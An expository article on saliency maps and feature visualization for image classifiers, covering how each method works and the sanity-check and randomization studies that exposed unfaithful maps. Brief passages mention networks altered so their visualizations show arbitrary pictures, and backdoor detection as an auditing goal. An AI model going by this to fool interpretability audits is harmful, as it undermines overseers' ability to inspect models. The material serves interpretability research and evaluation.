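# Feature visualization and saliency maps: what sanity checks, human studies and manipulation results showed

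## How saliency maps and feature visualizations are made

Researchers use saliency maps and feature visualizations to study how artificial neural networks process images. A saliency map, or attribution map, is a heat map over one input image that scores how much each pixel or region mattered to the network's output. A feature visualization is a synthetic image meant to show what one part of the network responds to in general. It is made by activation maximization, an optimization procedure that builds an image to excite that part as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described the two as the major threads of a young field devoted to making neural networks interpretable to people, and they were still its leading tools for image models around 2021.

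Saliency maps and feature visualizations can look convincing without being faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some saliency methods produce much the same map after random numbers replace all the network's learned parameters. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) modified networks so that their feature visualizations show arbitrary pictures while the networks still classify photographs almost exactly as before. Most of the reasons for such results lie in how the pictures are made.

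### The network behind the pictures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "gazelle" or "tiger cat". It receives the photograph $x$ as a list of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. It predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each $\exp(S_c)$ by the sum of the exponentials over all classes.

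A neural network computes these scores in layers, each made of many neurons. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum $z$ through a simple function. This is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them over many labeled examples until the right classes tend to score highest, so the weights store what the network has learned.

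In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights slides across the whole image and produces an activation at each position. The activation is large where the local pattern matches the weights. The resulting map of activations is called a channel. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) describe a layer's output as a block of numbers with a width, a height and a number of channels. A "unit" is either a single neuron or a whole channel, treated as one detector with a measurable activation.

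In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a classifier typical of the period, with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer below. The first convolutional layer had 64 channels and the others had 256, and the final fully connected layer produced scores for 1,000 classes. They trained the network on 1.2 million labeled photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. For 17.7% of new images, the correct class was not among the network's five highest scores.

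Any number that the network computes, such as the score for "gazelle", has a gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient is a list with one slope per pixel value, giving how fast the score would rise or fall if that value went up by a tiny amount. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all the slopes in a single backward pass through the layers. Training uses the same algorithm to find slopes with respect to the weights, and then changes the weights. To make either kind of picture, researchers freeze the weights and take slopes with respect to the image. Most saliency methods display some version of those slopes, while feature visualization uses them to change the image so that the chosen number increases.

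### Seven recipes for a saliency map

**The gradient.** Simonyan and colleagues started from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient:

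$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

For display, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient and kept the largest of the three color values at each pixel. They wanted to locate the evidence for a class in one image with a single backward pass and no annotation beyond class labels. To test the maps, they used a color segmentation program to grow each one into an object outline, then drew a box around it. In the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, this method had a 46.4% error, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from localization data. Raw gradients evidently carry some information about where objects are, although the color segmentation also contributed to this result.

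Gradient maps often look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image, and they can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the second defect, called saturation, with the network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which has one input and one ReLU. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method assigns the input no importance, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

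**Gradient times input** multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. It was meant to sharpen the map and to measure how much each pixel contributes to the output, rather than how sensitive the output is to it. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016) explains the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model. In the one-ReLU example, it fails as badly as the gradient does, because the gradient is zero and multiplying it by the input of two still gives zero.

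Multiplying the gradient by the input also has side effects, which *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes. If black has the value 0, black pixels are always zero in the map, so a black ball on a white background won't show up even when the classifier recognizes it correctly. A sharp edge in the photograph can also appear in the map when the gradient has no edge there, so some of the map's apparent detail may come from the photograph rather than the classifier.

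**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along a route instead of at one point. The route is the straight line from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually all black, to the actual image:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice one replaces the integral with an average over $m$ equally spaced points, the form that *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) gives:

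$$IG_i(x) \approx \frac{x_i - \bar{x}_i}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \frac{k}{m}(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the average slope. In the one-ReLU example with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 along the first half of the route and 0 along the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness.

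Sundararajan and colleagues based their case for the method on requirements that an attribution method should meet, because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artifacts of altering the image from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. One requirement is sensitivity, which means that if the input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the output differs too, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. Another is implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function must receive identical attributions. They also proved that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, theirs is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

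The requirements still leave some freedom in the choice of method. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing and averages over many paths, splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and at the baseline. This holds even for a network with random weights, and it is little evidence of what a person will learn from the map. When the baseline is black, the factor $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ also brings back the black-ball problem, because it is zero for every black pixel.

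**SmoothGrad.** Smilkov and colleagues went after the noise. They took one image and moved it a tiny distance in a random direction, so little that a person could not see the change and the network's classification stayed correct. The slopes for a single pixel nevertheless swung sharply along the way. If the gradient at one exact point is partly an accident of that point, an average over the neighborhood should be more informative:

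$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Each $g_j$ is a new sample of random noise. A noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and the maps hardly changed beyond about 50 samples. The same averaging can be applied to any other method in this list. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured why it helps, and they judged the results by eye on 200 images because they had no ground truth to measure against. They looked for maps that highlighted the object and distinguished two objects in the same picture. Both criteria are reasonable, but a map can meet them without being faithful.

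**Guided Backpropagation.** Springenberg and colleagues wanted sharper pictures of what excites units in the higher layers, where an earlier technique, the deconvolutional network, gave no recognizable structure in their network. They changed the backward pass itself. Suppose a slope $g$ arrives from above at a ReLU whose input on the forward pass was $z$. Ordinary backpropagation hands $g$ down if $z$ was positive. The deconvolutional network hands it down if $g$ is positive. Guided Backpropagation requires both:

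$$g_{\text{down}} = g \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[g > 0]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rule discards every path along which a neuron would lower the activation under study. The resulting map is clean and detailed, but Springenberg and colleagues point out that it is no longer a true gradient. Smilkov and colleagues found that the rule's maps were the sharpest of those they compared but the worst at separating two objects in the same image.

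**Grad-CAM.** That last weakness is what Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, set out to fix. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation draws nearly the same picture whichever class one asks about. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where channels tend to respond to parts of objects and still keep track of position. First it gives each channel $A^k$ a weight for the class, by averaging the slopes over all $Z$ positions in the channel:

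$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Then it adds up the channels with these weights and keeps the positive part:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The maps for "cat" and "dog" now each cover the right animal. In an ImageNet localization test on one standard network, boxes from Grad-CAM had a 56.5% error for the top class, compared with 61.1% for the plain gradient. But Grad-CAM's map has lower resolution. On the networks of the time, it was a grid of 14 by 14 cells that had to be stretched over the whole photograph.

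Selvaraju and colleagues restored the lost detail with **Guided Grad-CAM**, which multiplies the stretched Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes, and leaves out the dog. All of the fine detail comes from the Guided Backpropagation map, so any fault in that method carries over to the combined map.

These methods all produce signed numbers that must be converted to colors, and the choice of conversion considerably changes how the map looks. Many researchers show absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that this made maps clearer on ImageNet, where the sign of a slope depends on context. For example, brightening a white ball on a dark background pushes the score in the opposite direction from brightening a dark ball on a light background. They also cap the top 1% of values, because a few extreme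 pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map black.

### Feature visualization as an algorithm

The same gradient, applied over and over, produces a feature visualization. Let $a(x)$ be the activation of a chosen unit on image $x$. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, state the goal as finding

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

No formula gives the answer directly, so one searches for it:

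1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the unit's activation.
3. Backpropagate to get the slope of that activation with respect to every pixel.
4. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation: $x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \partial a / \partial x$, where $\eta$ sets the step size.
5. Repeat, for instance 1,000 times, the number that Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use.

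The search finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest, and a different starting image may lead to a different picture. When the unit represents a class, researchers generally maximize its raw score rather than its softmax probability. The probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fell, and Simonyan and colleagues got poor pictures when they maximized it.

Without modification, this procedure usually produces an unrecognizable image that looks like static. The image is in a sense correct, because it excites the unit very strongly. Zhu and Cangelosi trace the static to the gradient, which often has large components in fine, rapidly alternating patterns of pixels. Photographs contain little of this kind of pattern, but networks respond strongly to it. The same weakness is exploited by adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice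 that cause a network to misclassify them.

To get something legible, researchers restrict the search with regularizers, which are penalties or constraints that favor some images over others. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a penalty on overall pixel intensity, $\lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists several more: penalizing differences between neighboring pixels, shifting, rotating or rescaling the image at random, and drawing the image with a generative network that has learned what photographs look like. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels and update those. With a random transformation $\tau$ and a penalty $R$, the objective becomes roughly

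$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[a(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x)$$

The random transformations suppress static because its effect depends on exact alignment with the network's weights, so shifting it by a few pixels removes much of that effect. Patterns that keep their effect when shifted, rotated and resized grow stronger with each optimization step.

The final image depends on both the unit and the regularizer. A smoothness penalty makes images smooth even if smoothness has no effect on the unit, and a generative network may add lifelike lighting, backgrounds and textures that don't affect the unit either. Zhu and Cangelosi note that working with frequencies may also change which peak the search reaches. A viewer cannot tell from the image alone whether a given feature comes from the unit or the regularizer.

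Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), an announcement of the article by Olah and colleagues, shows visualizations of units in the image classifier GoogLeNet in order of depth, with edges in the early layers, then textures, patterns and parts of objects. Zhu and Cangelosi found a similar progression in MobileNet, a small convolutional network. In all four networks they examined, visualizing the "ladybug" unit produced red-and-black spotted patterns. The pictures were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines in the only non-convolutional network, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others.

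A much simpler way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate it most. These natural exemplars need no optimization or regularizer, and they show how the unit responds to the kind of image the network is for. But each photograph contains many features at once. If a unit's top images all show dogs on grass, the unit may respond to the dog, the grass, or some texture in the fur. A synthetic image, in principle, contains only what raises the activation, and Zhu and Cangelosi consider this separation of causes from correlates the main attraction of optimization. Nguyen and colleagues add that synthesis does not require access to the training images, which may be unavailable, and gives the experimenter more control over content.

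Units in high layers often respond to many different-looking things, and Springenberg and colleagues concluded that no single image captures what such a unit prefers. This limits what one synthetic image can show, whereas a set of nine photographs will include some of that variety.

### What researchers hoped for around 2021

Researchers mostly hoped that saliency maps would have practical uses. Sundararajan and colleagues imagined a doctor seeing which part of a scan led to a network's diagnosis and so learning where to trust it. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that explanations would expose failure modes while a system is weaker than people, establish appropriate trust once it is about equal, and teach people once it is stronger. Adebayo and colleagues listed debugging, discovering bias and complying with regulation among the common hopes. Nguyen and colleagues proposed making feature visualization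 a standard part of testing AI applications, and Geirhos and colleagues noted that others had suggested using it to audit models.

Google's 2018 blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposed combining feature visualization with attribution. For example, feature visualization would show that a unit had detected a floppy ear, and attribution would show how much the ear raised the probability of "Labrador retriever". The post came with Lucid, a free software library that let anyone make such pictures by opening a notebook and clicking a button.

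The most ambitious plan was to interpret a whole network unit by unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. A circuit is a group of units together with the weights between them. If the pictures suggest that one unit responds to wheels and another to car windows, and both feed a third unit through positive weights, one may guess that the third detects cars, and then check. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared the recurrence of the same circuits across networks to the similar anatomies of different animals. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, in a post on *Zoom In*, welcomed the claims as concrete and testable enough to build a field on. Much of this plan depended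 on the pictures, since mislabeling a unit leads to misreading every circuit that contains it. In 2017, Olah and colleagues had called feature visualization one of the most promising directions available, but added that it would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Under monitoring, they asked for detectors that warn operators of anomalies and novel misuse, outputs that honestly convey the model's knowledge and confidence, and ways to find hidden functionality, including backdoors (misbehavior that an attacker plants and a secret trigger sets off) and hazardous capabilities that nobody intended. The list has no heading for transparency or interpretability, but they did ask for tools to inspect models and foresee jumps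 in capability, and suggested trying to predict what a model can do from its weights alone. They also wanted researchers to plant known flaws in models to test whether detection methods find them.

A follow-up post that Hendrycks co-wrote in 2022 gave transparency its own entry, with the highest rating for importance and the lowest for tractability. Its goal was a tool that would let a person predict how a model behaves in various situations "without testing it". By that measure the field had missed its targets, such as using transparency tools to find functionality that another person had implanted, and the post listed nearly all work on saliency maps among the areas "known to be bad". It did recommend research that criticizes explanation methods and exposes the limits of auditing. The entry also included objections that Hendrycks and his co-authors did not necessarily share, such as that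 the area had no metrics and little to show for tens of millions of dollars in funding. Another objection, to interpreting networks neuron by neuron, was that even with a label on each of a model's millions of neurons, a person might be unable to say what the model would do, especially if a typical label named a combination of a whisker angle, a keyboard letter and a kind of noise that is hard to describe.

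## Testing saliency maps by randomizing the model or the labels

Saliency maps are hard to grade because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network used. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested a weaker requirement than correctness. They reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, it has to change when someone destroys that learning.

Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same. An invariance disqualifies a method only for tasks that depend on what the method ignores. For example, someone debugging a network wants to see the effect of its weights, so a map that does not vary with the weights is useless for debugging. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" checks for this with a parameter randomization test. Similarly, if researchers assign diagnoses to CT scans at random, retrain the network, and get the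 same explanation as before, the explanation had nothing to do with how scans relate to diagnoses. The paper checks for this with a label randomization test, which it calls the data randomization test.

### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran their main tests on Inception v3, a deep convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet whose top five predictions include the correct class for 93.9% of test images. They divided the network into 17 stages. In a procedure they call cascading randomization, they first replaced the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and recomputed every saliency map. They then randomized the next stage down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. The predictions are worthless from the first step, although the layers not yet randomized still detect what they detected before.

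They drew the new values from a normal distribution centered on zero with the extremes cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution. They also ran the test on a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). On MNIST, the convolutional network was 99.2% accurate and the fully connected one was 98.7% accurate.

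In a second version of the test, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. This shows which layers a map depends on. In the cascading version, earlier blocks stay randomized as new ones are added, so a change at stage ten might be due to any of the ten blocks randomized so far.

To compare the maps before and after, they used four measures in addition to looking at them:

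- Rank correlation of the absolute values. This orders the pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, and checks how far the two orderings agree.
- Rank correlation of the signed values, where a strongly negative pixel comes last instead of near the top.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures window by window for similar local brightness, contrast and pattern.
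- HOG correlation. A histogram of gradients records which way the edges run in each small cell of a picture, and the measure is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the histograms of the two maps.

They calibrated the measures by comparing real saliency maps with pure noise, and noise with noise. Nearly all the scores were within 0.005 of zero, and the largest was 0.078, for HOG correlation between two noise images. High scores therefore do not arise by chance. But two maps could also be similar because they come from the same photograph, and the calibration does not test for this.

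### Which maps changed

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the model's weights were randomized. This is easy to understand for the gradient, because the gradient map of a linear model is just its weights.

The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized. Randomizing any single layer also left the maps almost the same. They also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays. Its map for one X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a copy with completely random weights, so a doctor looking at the second map could not tell that it came from an untrained network.

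The results for Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM are less secure than the others. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of the two guided methods, so by that measure it looks as insensitive as they do. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are so coarse that two of them can score as similar even when they highlight different areas. For Guided Grad-CAM, a reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' submission noticed that the maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps next to them. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps, so it should be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero, but in the reviewer's example it wasn't. The published version still reports that Guided Grad-CAM does not change, although one would expect it to change, at least in its coarse outlines, if Grad-CAM maps really do.

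The test can only rule methods out. A map may depend on every weight in the network and still highlight the wrong pixels, and the same reviewer remarked that the checks identify bad explanations but not really good ones. Adebayo and colleagues presented the work as a step towards stricter evaluation rather than a verdict on existing methods. Later critics also questioned what a failure means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), for example, found that the outcome depends on the data. Cascading randomization has nevertheless become a routine check on new methods, and Geirhos and colleagues later devised a comparable one for feature visualizations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomization to HiT, a transformer-based image classifier. It finds a low correlation between the maps before and after, and overinterprets this as a sign that the highlighted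 regions are what the model sees.

### Why absolute values hide the scrambled signs

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how similarity was measured. In both methods' maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG correlation also rated the maps as similar to the originals. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation curves for both methods and the plain gradient coincide, so by this measure all three are equally sensitive to the weights.

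A four-pixel image is enough to see how both can be true. Let the pixels be $x = (0, 0.8, 1, 0)$, with 0 for black, and let the model be linear with trained weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5, 3)$. The gradient is $w$, and gradient times input gives

$$x \odot w = (0, -0.8, 0.5, 0),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Now replace the weights with random ones, $w' = (-1, 0.7, -0.6, 2)$:

$$x \odot w' = (0, 0.56, -0.6, 0).$$

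The same two pixels have nonzero scores in both maps. The fourth pixel has the largest weight in both models but scores zero because it is black. With signs, the two maps rank the pixels in opposite order, so their rank correlation is −1. With absolute values, the maps become $(0, 0.8, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.56, 0.6, 0)$, and the correlation is 0.78. In an image with thousands of pixels, a random weight has the same sign as the trained one about half the time, so the signed correlation is near zero instead of −1. The outline of the bird remains visible because it is already in $x$.

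Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers here. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so averaging the slope along the path from the baseline $\bar{x}$ gives $w$, and the attribution is $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$. Adebayo and colleagues print this result with an extra factor of ½, which must be wrong because it breaks completeness, the property, proved by Sundararajan and colleagues, that the scores add up to the change in output. In the example with a black baseline, the output goes from 0 to −0.3, and the scores −0.8 and 0.5 add up to −0.3, while half of each would give −0.15. The error does not affect the argument, since halving every score leaves the ranking and the picture unchanged.

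Adebayo and colleagues checked that this also happens with real photographs. They multiplied ImageNet images by pairs of random vectors standing in for gradients, and compared the two products. The input dominated even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods that multiply the input by a gradient could mostly be returning the input whenever the gradient is as noisy as it usually looks. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) attributes Integrated Gradients' failure of the check on images to the multiplier $(x - \bar{x})$, which does not depend on the model's parameters.

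Before the full study came out, researchers already disagreed about how much of the similarity was an artifact of the measurement. A workshop paper from earlier in 2018, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues), used only absolute values, averaged over 200 images. It drew a much more sweeping conclusion than the full study, that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. Even the plain gradient, after an initial drop, stayed fairly consistent through the middle blocks of Inception v3. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply that dealt with Integrated Gradients on MNIST, traced the finding to two choices in the analysis.

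Black pixels accounted for part of the rank correlation between saliency maps from the trained and randomized networks. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score exactly zero for any network. Shared zeros raise the correlation. Two unrelated lists of random positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 once the same half of their entries is zero in both. When Sundararajan and Taly recomputed the correlation over only the nonblack pixels, it fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. They could also explain the remainder. When they multiplied the digit images by random vectors and took absolute values, the correlation between two such products averaged 0.424, about where the randomized networks had leveled off.

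The other choice was to drop the signs of the scores. When Sundararajan and Taly kept them, the correlation went to zero even with the black pixels included. In maps that used separate colors for positive and negative scores, parts of a figure 8 changed from one color to the other as the network was randomized, and whole strokes broke into disjointed pieces. They said they had not shown the method to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it to be untrustworthy.

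The full study reported both kinds of correlation and replaced the general claim with results for each method. The two sides disagree less about Integrated Gradients than the titles of their papers suggest. Its signed values depend on the model's weights, so someone who uses those values directly gets information about the model. The usual heat map shows absolute values, and most of what a viewer recognizes in it comes from the photograph.

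### Retraining on shuffled labels

For the label randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 3, and trained a new network on them. Shuffling removes any link between an image's appearance and its label, but a large enough network can still memorize the label of each image. They trained the network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, though it did no better than guessing on new images. Then they compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both. They ran this test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST but not on ImageNet.

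Unlike a network with random weights, a network trained on shuffled labels has learned something, and its weights have the kind of structure that training produces, but it hasn't learned what a 7 looks like.

Gradient maps changed substantially, with and without SmoothGrad's averaging, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into less connected patches. Guided Backpropagation did somewhat worse than these methods but better than it had in the first test. Its maps visibly changed, but the map of a handwritten 0 from the network trained on shuffled labels still had positive scores over most of the digit, which would look plausible to a viewer. Many signs changed in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could well mistake these maps for those of a properly trained network.

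An unchanged map is harder to interpret in this test than in the first. One of the reviewers pointed out that a network might use the same features to classify an image as to memorize it. If so, a faithful map could look similar for a network trained on the true labels and one trained on random labels. The reviewer agreed that one would hope to see a difference, but still wanted a thorough discussion of the point after reading the reply to the reviews. The first test avoids this problem because a network with random weights has no learned features.

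### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, without any model, training or classes. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs (a junco, an ear of corn and a terrier) with Inception v3's saliency maps for the same photographs, and found the resemblance striking. The maps most similar to the edge detector's output, by SSIM, came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps barely changed under randomization. They also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much as they had for the full photograph.

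They saw a risk of confirmation bias in this. People expect an explanation of the answer "bird" to show a bird's outline, so an edge detector seems to explain the classification, although it would trace the same outline if the network had answered "corn".

To see where the edges come from, they worked through a network small enough to solve by hand. It slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a gray image, applies the ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

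$$\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big), \qquad (w * x)_{ij} = \sum_{k,l=-1}^{1} w_{kl}\, x_{i-k,\,j-l}$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}.$$

In this formula, a pixel's score depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. The pixel's brightness does not appear. In an even region, the ReLUs are all on or all off together, so every pixel gets the same score. Near an edge, some are on and some are off, so the score is different.

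The same thing happens in a single row of pixels with a filter of three weights, $w_{-1} = -2$, $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = 2$. Let the row be 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, continuing at the same brightness on both sides. The filter's output is positive everywhere except at the two pixels next to the jump, where it is −7 and −3, so those two ReLUs are off. The gradients at the six pixels are 1, −1, −2, 2, 3, 1. They differ from 1 only around the jump and equal 1 in the rest of the row, both dark and bright. Different weights would change these numbers, but the gradient would still be constant within each flat part away from the jump.

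Adebayo and colleagues suggested that perhaps something similar applies to many stacked layers. One reviewer called the analysis "hand wavy" and noted that the bird maps also include many parts that are not edges. Another objected that a network of this kind is more or less an edge detector with a sum at the end, so a map full of edges might describe it accurately. A third was not surprised that the maps resembled the edge detector's output, since trained networks do process edges and shapes, and wanted to see a simple correlation between the two.

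Another problem with the analysis is that it also applies to the plain gradient, which passes the randomization test on deep networks. Some other property of Guided Backpropagation must therefore account for its failure.

### Guided Backpropagation as recovery of the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) traced that property to Guided Backpropagation's extra rule of discarding negative gradients during the backward pass. They proved that in a simple random network, this rule makes the method approximately reproduce its input.

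Their network has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. All weights are random, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. Write $y^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th patch of the image, $w^{(i)}$ for the $i$-th filter and $V_{ij,k}$ for the weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to class $k$. What Guided Backpropagation sends back to patch $j$ is

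$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0, V_{ij,k})\; w^{(i)}\; \mathbf{1}\big[w^{(i)} \cdot y^{(j)} > 0\big],$$

and the map is the sum of these contributions, each put back at the position of its patch.

The last factor admits a filter only if it responds positively to the patch. Random filters point in all directions equally, but the ones that respond positively to a patch lean towards that patch. Their sideways components cancel when one averages over many of them, and what remains is the patch itself:

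$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The first factor, $\max(0, V_{ij,k})$, is never negative, so it cannot undo this. With many filters, the map therefore reproduces each patch up to a scale factor, and the patches together form the image. The class $k$ affects the map only through the weights $V_{ij,k}$, whose average is the same for every class, so the map is also the same for every class.

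The plain gradient keeps the sign of $V_{ij,k}$. In a network with random weights, positive and negative weights are equally common, so their contributions cancel, and Nie and colleagues proved that the resulting map is close to pure noise. Noise is the right map for a network that has learned nothing, which is why the gradient passes the parameter randomization test.

The recovery is approximate. The proof treats all patches as equally strong and requires enough filters for the averages to settle. Nie and colleagues estimate that, for filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colors, keeping the error below 0.1 takes at most on the order of a thousand filters. The number required grows with filter size, so small filters are essential. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognizable picture of a tabby cat. A fully connected network, in which every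 neuron receives the whole image as input, produced noise with 4,096 hidden neurons. Even with 70,000 neurons and a smaller image, it did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The theorem assumes random weights, so it does not cover trained networks. For these, Nie and colleagues argue less formally that the method recovers part of the image. Filters in the first layer of a trained network mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges activate nothing and drop out of the map, and later convolutional layers remove more patches. They say the remaining patches are the same for every class because backpropagating from different neurons in the first fully connected layer produces nearly identical pictures. Their direct evidence for this last step is thin. They show that the weights of two randomly chosen neurons have similar histograms, but two neurons can have similar histograms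 even if their weights are arranged quite differently.

The experiments on trained networks are more persuasive. Nie and colleagues used VGG-16, a standard classifier with 16 layers of weights, and computed maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The two gradient maps differed far more than the two Guided Backpropagation maps. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

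In another experiment, they loaded the trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the rest random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, the Guided Backpropagation map lost more of the background. Once all the convolutional layers were loaded, training the fully connected layers above them made almost no difference to the map. This qualifies Adebayo and colleagues' finding that the maps do not change at all. In VGG-16, the map of a fully random network shows every fine detail of the photograph, while the trained network's map leaves out much of the background. Guided Backpropagation does reflect some learned weights, mainly those of the early layers, but the network's choice between a panda and a busby depends on the later layers.

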